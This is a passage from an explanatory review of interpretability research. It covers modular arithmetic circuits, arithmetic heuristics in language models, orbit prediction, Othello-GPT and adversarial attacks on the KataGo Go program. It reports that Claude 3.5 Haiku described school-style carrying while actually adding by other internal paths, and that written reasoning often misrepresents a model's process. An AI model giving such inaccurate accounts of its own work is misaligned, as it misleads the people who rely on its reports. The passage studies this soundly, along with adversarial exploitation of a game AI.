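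Both networks had perfect accuracy, so Zhong and colleagues compared their scores and internal values to tell which method each used. The pizza network's score for the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts, but the clock network's did not. With the pizza network restricted to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent.

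Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks changed from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer networks that reached 100 per cent on unseen sums, only about a third arranged their numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 per cent. The researchers left the others for later study, so the methods of many networks with perfect scores remained unknown.

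How different the methods are depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the varied solutions are versions of a single abstract algorithm. Similar computations also occur in other kinds of network, such as diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model that learned to add numbers shown as images. In the simplest version of the task, where each number always had the same picture, the model combined waves using the same trigonometric identities.

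Researchers can also miss a simple rule by using the wrong mathematical tool to look for it. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the use of a tool designed for addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, a few frequencies stand out, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition. This conversion works modulo 7, for example, because every number from 1 to 6 is equivalent to a power of 3. The number 5 is equivalent to 3⁵, and 4 to 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁹. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps modulo 7, so 3⁹ is equivalent to 3³, which is equivalent to 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 5 times 4 is 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

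### Partial rules in language models

A general language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and the sums in that text don't wrap around. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

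The researchers located the relevant parts using activation patching. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =". They also run it on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its internal values. They then rerun the first problem, replacing one component's output with the saved value. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158, or more likely to answer 38, that component matters for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position. The later feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, produce the answer. About 200 units in each of these layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly.

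The researchers mapped how strongly each of these units responded to every pair of numbers. Many responded to conditions that a person can name, such as the first number being even, a number or the result lying in a certain range, or the digits fitting a pattern. One unit responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two numbers and often passed information to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

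No single unit of this kind can determine an answer, but several together can. The table shows a simplified example for 226 − 68, in which each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it. The first rule is the real one just described, and the other three are invented.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 130 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **4** |
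| 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the important units to at least one type of rule. They tested these labels by switching off all the units of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 per cent on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. A partial fall would be expected if several rules support each answer. In a second test, they switched off a different set of units for each sum, chosen only from the rules that should apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units belonging to other rules. In Pythia, removing 25 units per layer in this way brought accuracy close to zero.

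In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B, the units' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on the sums the model got wrong, either because some units failed to respond when they should have or because they raised the right number's score too little. The difference was small, so it explains the errors only roughly. Counting the applicable rules does not predict which sums a model gets wrong, since those sums had more applicable units on average.

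The researchers examined copies of Pythia that its developers had published from different stages of training, and found no change like the one in the modular network. The partial rules built up gradually, and they already accounted for most correct answers in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well. Researchers have found a similar collection of rules in a network trained on the board game Othello.

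Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the labels. People chose the categories, and a unit counted as following a rule if the sums that activated it overlapped enough with the sums the rule predicted. A pattern no one had thought of would therefore get no label or the wrong one. Modular multiplication shows how much the choice of terms can matter.

### A helix and two paths

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested Llama3.1-8B and two models that Nikankin and colleagues had also used, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent.

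These models represent a number using a straight line and four circles. Position along the line increases with the size of the number. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the ten-number circle gives the last digit and the two-number circle shows whether the number is odd or even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. It needs only nine values per number, one for the line and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

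In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is six tenths of a turn on the ten-number circle and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the last digit is 5. On the hundred-number circle, the two angles add up to 95 hundredths of a turn, which fits both 95 and 195. The line distinguishes between them. This is the clock method with periods suited to decimal numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by patching a nine-value helix reconstruction of a number into the model. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the model's real internal values and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result was not simply due to the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. They also found that attention heads bring the two numbers' helices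 to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

The straight line alone would not be accurate enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's number representations very closely and tried adding along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80 per cent of the time. Circles keep small errors from changing the last digit.

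In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum, 36 + 59, in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, called features, and mapped how these affect one another. They found one path that uses rough sizes, in which features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A second path uses last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

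The last-digit feature works like an entry in a small table, but it was active in tables of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs and academic references as well as in textbook sums. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. A memorised list of sums would not explain why the same feature helps to complete a reference.

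Lindsey and colleagues warn that their maps gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Their work shows that Haiku can add using these two paths, but not how often it does.

### Do the accounts conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same behaviour. A unit that reads the two-number circle responds to even numbers, and one that reads the ten-number circle responds to a particular last digit. A unit that reads the line or the hundred-number circle could respond to a range. Nikankin and colleagues catalogued partial rules of these kinds. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important units repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as the helix account predicts. The two paths in Haiku also fit both accounts, because each is a partial rule and together they resemble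 reading a number's position from a line and a circle.

It is still unclear how the models carry out the middle step. If they use the clock method, they should multiply sines and cosines to turn two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does this, but they could not isolate the step. In Haiku, the corresponding step looked more like a table of last digits. A table with an entry for every pair of last digits would work for all whole numbers, so this part of the method could be systematic without any trigonometry.

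The models may also differ. The helix for the sum explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of GPT-J's, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that Llama uses additional methods. Nikankin and colleagues drew their main examples from the closely related Llama3-8B. They also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, for which the model used partly different units, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on addition. On some other tasks they tested, the helix captured less of what the model used than a general statistical summary of the same size.

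The evidence best supports the view that these models represent numbers in a regular, partly periodic way, then combine many partial results to choose an answer. This is more organised than the word "bag" suggests, but GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so "algorithm" would overstate its reliability. Its method is still a heuristic solution, because it gives right answers for only part of the task's inputs.

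All three studies also used models that represent at least small numbers as single tokens. Column addition depends on lining up separate digits, as Nikankin and colleagues point out, so a model that receives each digit as a separate token may learn something closer to the human method. Gemma-2-9B is one such model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that it must need extra steps to combine the digits.

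### Errors that look like forgotten carries

A person who adds 36 and 59 in columns but forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is 10 too low. Of the wrong numbers GPT-J gave, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Someone who looked only at the answers might conclude that the model had learned column addition and sometimes failed to carry.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J's answers were 10 too low because it forgot to carry. Forgetting to carry can cause this error only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, so most of these errors should have come from such sums. But such sums were no more common among them than among the other errors. The researchers trace the errors to the final stage, where the model turns the helix into an answer. The scores GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below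 the right answer also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common than answers that are too high.

Nikankin and colleagues also traced the problem to the final scores, but they describe it as partial rules giving the right answer too little support. Haiku's two-path method could produce the same kind of error, because if the rough estimate is too far off, the method would give a wrong number with the right last digit.

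All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse with larger numbers. People may well do worse too, but that would not mean that people and models use the same method. GPT-J's difficulty seems to come from its general bias toward smaller answers, whereas column addition gets harder mainly because there are more digits and more carries. None of these studies gave people the same sums, so apart from the test for carrying, they cannot show how closely the models' errors match human errors. A proper comparison would also have to match time limits and record whether people worked on paper or in their heads.

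### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, the method taught in school. Their map of how the model produced 95 in this conversation showed the same rough-size and last-digit features as before.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe carrying. It learned to add because training rewarded right answers, whatever internal method produced them, so the explanation did not have to match the method. The reply is a good description of how a person might add 36 and 59, but it is poor evidence of how Haiku did it. The same caution applies to anyone who asks a model to report its strategy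 in a psychology experiment, because the model can describe a human method while using a non-human one.

### Written steps and calculators

In all these results, the language models answered at once, without written steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark, like Nikankin and colleagues, kept the numbers small enough for the answer to be a single token, and Lindsey and colleagues asked for a one-word answer. A model can use some intermediate results without writing them down. When Haiku completed a line of code that contained (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9, but the rest of the expression led it to use the 9 in the multiplication and answer 27.

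Writing out the steps turns an addition problem into a series of small sums, because the model can read what it has already written, such as "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", when it produces the next step. Its overall procedure could then be the human one, even if it works out 6 + 9 internally by partial rules. Haiku's account of carrying was wrong about how it reached its one-word answer, but a similar account could be right about a sum it had worked through in writing.

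Lindsey and colleagues caution that a model's written steps also often misrepresent its internal process. One way to check is to change a digit in the written working and see whether the final answer changes with it. If it doesn't, the model probably got the answer some other way.

When a model passes a sum to a calculator, the calculator does the addition. The model still has to recognise that the problem calls for addition, enter the right numbers and use the result correctly. A high score with a calculator is therefore good evidence about the combined system, but little evidence about how the model adds on its own.

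## Predicting planets and board games without the underlying law or board

A language model can add fairly well without using the method taught in school. Similarly, a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence might predict planets' positions well without using Newton's laws, or legal moves in a board game without using the positions of the pieces. Researchers have compared networks with the known law and the true board. They did not measure how people predict planets or follow a game, so their results show whether a network has found the intended rule, but not whether it works like a person.

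### Accurate orbits, meaningless forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. This predicted their positions very well but did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from laws of motion and gravity that also apply to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also picked up Newton's laws. (A foundation model is one that developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks.)

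Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

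Newton's law of gravity gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output this force instead of the next position. If its orbit predictions had relied on Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough. But when they gave it 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

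They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions.

| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
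| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law when the predictions followed it.

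Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. That may be too strong, because they drew all five samples at random from the same test set, and this kind of search returns its best formula even if the predictions follow no law. It is safer to say that the transformer's force predictions followed no stable law.

Missing information about mass may also have contributed to the failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so its positions reveal very little about it. The simple method received the masses directly. But this can't explain the whole failure. For our own solar system, the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with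 comparable masses, where both move noticeably, and the search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/e^r.

Three commercial reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly on a small version of the test. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at 10 of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the force at the rest. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, but that was evidently not enough for them to apply it when the forces weren't labelled as forces.

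### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that follow from Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which measures how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task.

The researcher first postulates a state, meaning the facts that determine what happens next according to the law or the rules. For a solar system, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For a counter that moves along a row of squares, the state is just the square it is on. In the simplest version of the probe, the researcher then follows four steps:

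1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
3. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many datasets, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The probe does not measure accuracy, because a state that was not in the small dataset has no single right answer. It checks whether inputs with the same state get the same answer, and whether inputs with different states tend to get different ones:

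R-IB = E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x), m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's answer to x. The term 1(m(x), m(x′)) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and datasets. R-IB stands for inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB for inductive bias towards distinguishing state.

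Suppose a counter starts on square 1, R moves it one square to the right and L moves it one to the left. Dataset 1 labels square 2 with a 1 and square 3 with a 0, and dataset 2 does the opposite. A network might give these answers for four sequences of moves:

| Moves | Final square | Answer after dataset 1 | Answer after dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 0 | 0 |
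| RRRL | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The network's answers depend on the final square after dataset 1 and on the last move after dataset 2. R and RRL end on the same square, as do RR and RRRL. The answers match within both of these pairs after dataset 1 and within neither after dataset 2, so R-IB is 2/4 = 0.5. In the other four pairs, the sequences end on different squares. None of these pairs have matching answers after dataset 1 and two do after dataset 2, so D-IB is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

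A network that always based its answers on the square would score 1 on both measures. One that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, so a researcher needs both measures. With random labels, two states often share a label by chance, which lowers even a perfect network's raw D-IB. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

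The researchers ran the probe on rows of two to five squares, using networks already trained to predict the next move. On five squares, every network's top prediction was always legal. Yet the probe scores fell as the rows got longer, and on five squares the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and carries a summary forward, did much better, with 0.78 and 0.92. One likely reason is that the LSTM has to store the counter's position in its summary to keep making legal predictions, while a transformer can look back over all the moves each time.

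A solar system's state varies continuously, so for orbits the researchers measured how close two outputs were instead of whether they matched. The transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones, which is consistent with its poor force predictions.

### Better inputs and a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' transformer did not learn Newton's law because of how the task was set up. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Like the numbers in modular addition, the bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn which are close together. Using the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's true position from its internal representation with a linear formula. They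 got an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Distances this inaccurate make it hard to calculate a force from 1/r², although Liu and colleagues concede that the network might store positions in a more complicated form.

In small experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, they found that the quality of this map depended on the number of bins, V, and the number of training positions, D:

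1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins therefore reduces the shortfall but makes the positions coarser.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to build on its own earlier predictions, so small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct such errors. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins did for every size of training set they tried.

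Even then, Newton's law did not emerge until they also shortened the context, which is the number of past positions the network can use. If the time between positions is short, the next one follows approximately from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's gravity accelerates it by 1 towards the centre, and the time step is 0.2. If its previous position was (0.980, −0.199) and its current one is (1, 0), the formula gives 2 × (1, 0) − (0.980, −0.199) + (−1, 0) × 0.04 = (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true next position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions needs something like the acceleration term, and therefore the force, to predict the next one, whereas a network given 100 can fit an ellipse through them and continue along the curve.

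Liu and colleagues looked for both solutions by trying to calculate the force and the ellipse's measurements from the network's activations with a linear formula.

| Positions in context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate contexts gave intermediate results. The longer context also gave more accurate orbits. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse drawing on many points, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Fitting an ellipse is a systematic solution for a single planet around a sun because it works for every such orbit. It would become a shortcut if the task included a third heavy body, because that body would pull the planet off its ellipse but Newton's law would still apply.

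The reply makes the original result weaker evidence of a general limit on transformers, because the choice of bins and the long context probably contributed to the failure. It also strengthens the case that accurate prediction need not lead to Newton's law, since the network that predicted better had fitted ellipses. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equation of motion requires two positions, a hint that someone looking for an unknown law would not have.

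Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune the force-based network on forces or run the inductive bias probe, so it is also unclear whether it would have passed the original tests. The force can be read from the network's activations, but this does not prove that the network uses it. Their task was also easier, with one planet and a sun of the same mass every time, while the suns in the original data had different masses. When the mass varies, two positions are not enough to predict the third, because a heavier sun bends the planet's path more.

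### Othello and the legal moves

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. *MetaOthello* (2026) separates these rules into an update rule, which turns a board and a move into the next board, and a validation rule, which gives the legal moves on any board. A network that predicts moves is trained only on moves, and different boards can have the same legal moves.

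For example, suppose a row contains an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square, because doing so would trap the two white discs between black ones. If the second white disc were black instead, Black could still play there, trapping only the first. A network that gets the second disc's colour wrong can therefore still predict the legal moves correctly, unless that disc also matters in another line.

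Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on millions of Othello games. The networks' top predictions were legal moves 99.2 to 99.9 per cent of the time. In the inductive bias probe, with the full board as the state, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. The same architecture without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer more likely to use the state of the board on a new task.

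To see what the transformer relied on instead, the researchers split the pairs of different boards into pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second, so it was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves. All five networks showed this pattern, both in Othello and on the row of five squares. It is only a tendency, since a network that relied only on legal moves would score 0 for the first group. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when some discs were wrong, the legal moves on the predicted board often matched those on the true one.

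These Othello scores are limited because the inputs came from 210 ten-move openings that all lead to the same board, a tiny part of the game. Training on moves also clearly taught the transformer something useful about the board. After further fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer without the earlier training.

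Vafa and colleagues also report that probe scores are strongly correlated with accuracy on this task and two others like it. They combine the two scores by dividing R-IB by 1 − D-IB, so a higher number should be better. They report the size of each correlation but not its direction. The scores they publish for all ten networks give negative correlations with accuracy, of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Much of this comes from one untrained network that had an extreme ratio and did badly on the tasks. So the published figures are not evidence that a network with a better combined score will do better at new tasks about the board.

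### Reading the board from the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, had already found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello moves. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network could not have been relying on memorised games.

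They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, which add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Othello-GPT instead represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc's category changes every turn. Linear probes trained on these categories were up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

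To check that the network uses this representation of the board, both teams also edited it. Li and colleagues changed the state of a single square in the activations and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, versus 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding a single vector at each layer, with 0.10 errors instead of 2.72. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats Othello-GPT as a convincing example of a network that tracks the state of the world that produced its data.

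These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves. They are compatible with the low scores on the inductive bias probe, which tests what a network relies on after fine-tuning on a new task. A network could represent the board and still rely on the legal moves when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues also used a different, larger transformer.

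Othello-GPT may also use more than the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that once few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough, such as whether a square is surrounded by the player's own discs. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, so it may combine several methods.

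### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report, jylin04 and colleagues argue that the network works out the state of the board by combining many rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, one unit becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards representing the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to that part of the board and sometimes gives the wrong result, which later layers correct.

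The researchers found similar units for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and individual units in three of the later layers recognised about 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. But switching off such a unit usually reduced the probability of its move only slightly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for these rules automatically. In the sixth layer, short lists of conditions described 913 of the 2,048 units well. They then switched off the units linked to a particular pattern. For squares outside the centre, this cut a move's probability to nearly zero in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific but small, and the researchers conclude that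 the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves.

Readers of the 2024 report objected that a single algorithm could also look like a collection of local rules. A program that checks every square for legal moves performs many small tests. If a network performs them all at once, with separate units for each square, the connection between them is hard to see. One reader suggested checking whether a short description could generate all the rules. If every row had its own version of the A4 rule, for example, the units would amount to one procedure copied many times.

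This objection is more convincing for legal moves than for working out the board. A complete set of 1,036 correct checks would give the right moves on every board and could count as a systematic solution. But the rule for A4 gives wrong results that other rules have to correct, which is typical of a heuristic solution. The report acknowledges that the network could also use a more compact algorithm alongside these rules. As with addition in language models, the evidence so far covers only part of the network's computation.

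Othello-GPT's eight layers also limit which methods it can use. The obvious method, updating the board after every move, can take up to 60 consecutive steps. A person with a board would presumably work this way. But none of these studies gave people only a list of moves and asked for a legal next move, and without a board many people would probably lose track of the discs long before Othello-GPT did.

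## Go programs that beat professionals but lose to a strategy amateurs can learn

People and Go programs can play each other, so a difference in how they judge a position can decide a game. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, plays far better than any professional. Yet researchers have trained an opponent that beats KataGo in most games but loses to beginners.

### Stones, groups and liberties

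In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may also pass. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

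In this made-up position, 16 black stones (B) form a closed loop, and the dots are empty points:

```
. W W W W W .
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W . B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
. W W W W W .
```

The eight white stones inside have one liberty, the empty point beside them, which is also the loop's only liberty. If Black plays there, Black captures the eight white stones and the loop has plenty of liberties, but if White plays there, White captures all 16 black stones, because the rule of capture is the same for a loop as for any other shape.

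KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network, which learned from games KataGo played against itself, estimates which moves in a position are promising and how likely each side is to win. The search tries sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Its depth is usually given in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

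In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network from random weights to beat the strongest KataGo network of the time. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions and deeper search as it began to win.

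Their first attempt produced a trick that made KataGo pass too early and lose on the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained another opponent. This one learned to capture loops. Its training took about a million games and 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

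| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move. With ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour, even on an expensive home computer.

### How the loop wins

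In one game the researchers analysed, the opponent played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent. At move 20 the opponent began a small square group that looked certain to die. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a loop, and from move 74 the opponent slowly surrounded the loop. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost all the stones in the loop.

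KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of such a game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. KataGo applies the rule of capture correctly whenever a capture happens, but it errs in predicting whether a loop will survive.

People can also understand the strategy and use it by hand, unlike the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the opponent's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have since used it against several strong programs, including Leela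 Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

### Why ratings and deeper search did not reveal it

Elo ratings are based on players' results, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. A 400-point lead predicts ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues put KataGo at about 4,500 with a modest search depth, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. That gap predicts about 43 KataGo wins for every loss.

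Such predictions assume that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. The trained opponent breaks this assumption, because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to a novice on the research team. In over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, it ranked at about the level of a novice. Loops of this kind are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo could misjudge nearly all of them and keep its high rating. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although many enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo.

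Deeper search helps, but not reliably. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time with a billion visits. Opponents that beat deeper searches tended to set up the capture further ahead.

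### Why people see the danger

A person can defend the loop by counting liberties, as in the position above. The stones inside usually have few liberties, so capturing them in time saves the loop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. This estimate is the judgement of people who know the game well, not the result of an experiment on a sample of players.

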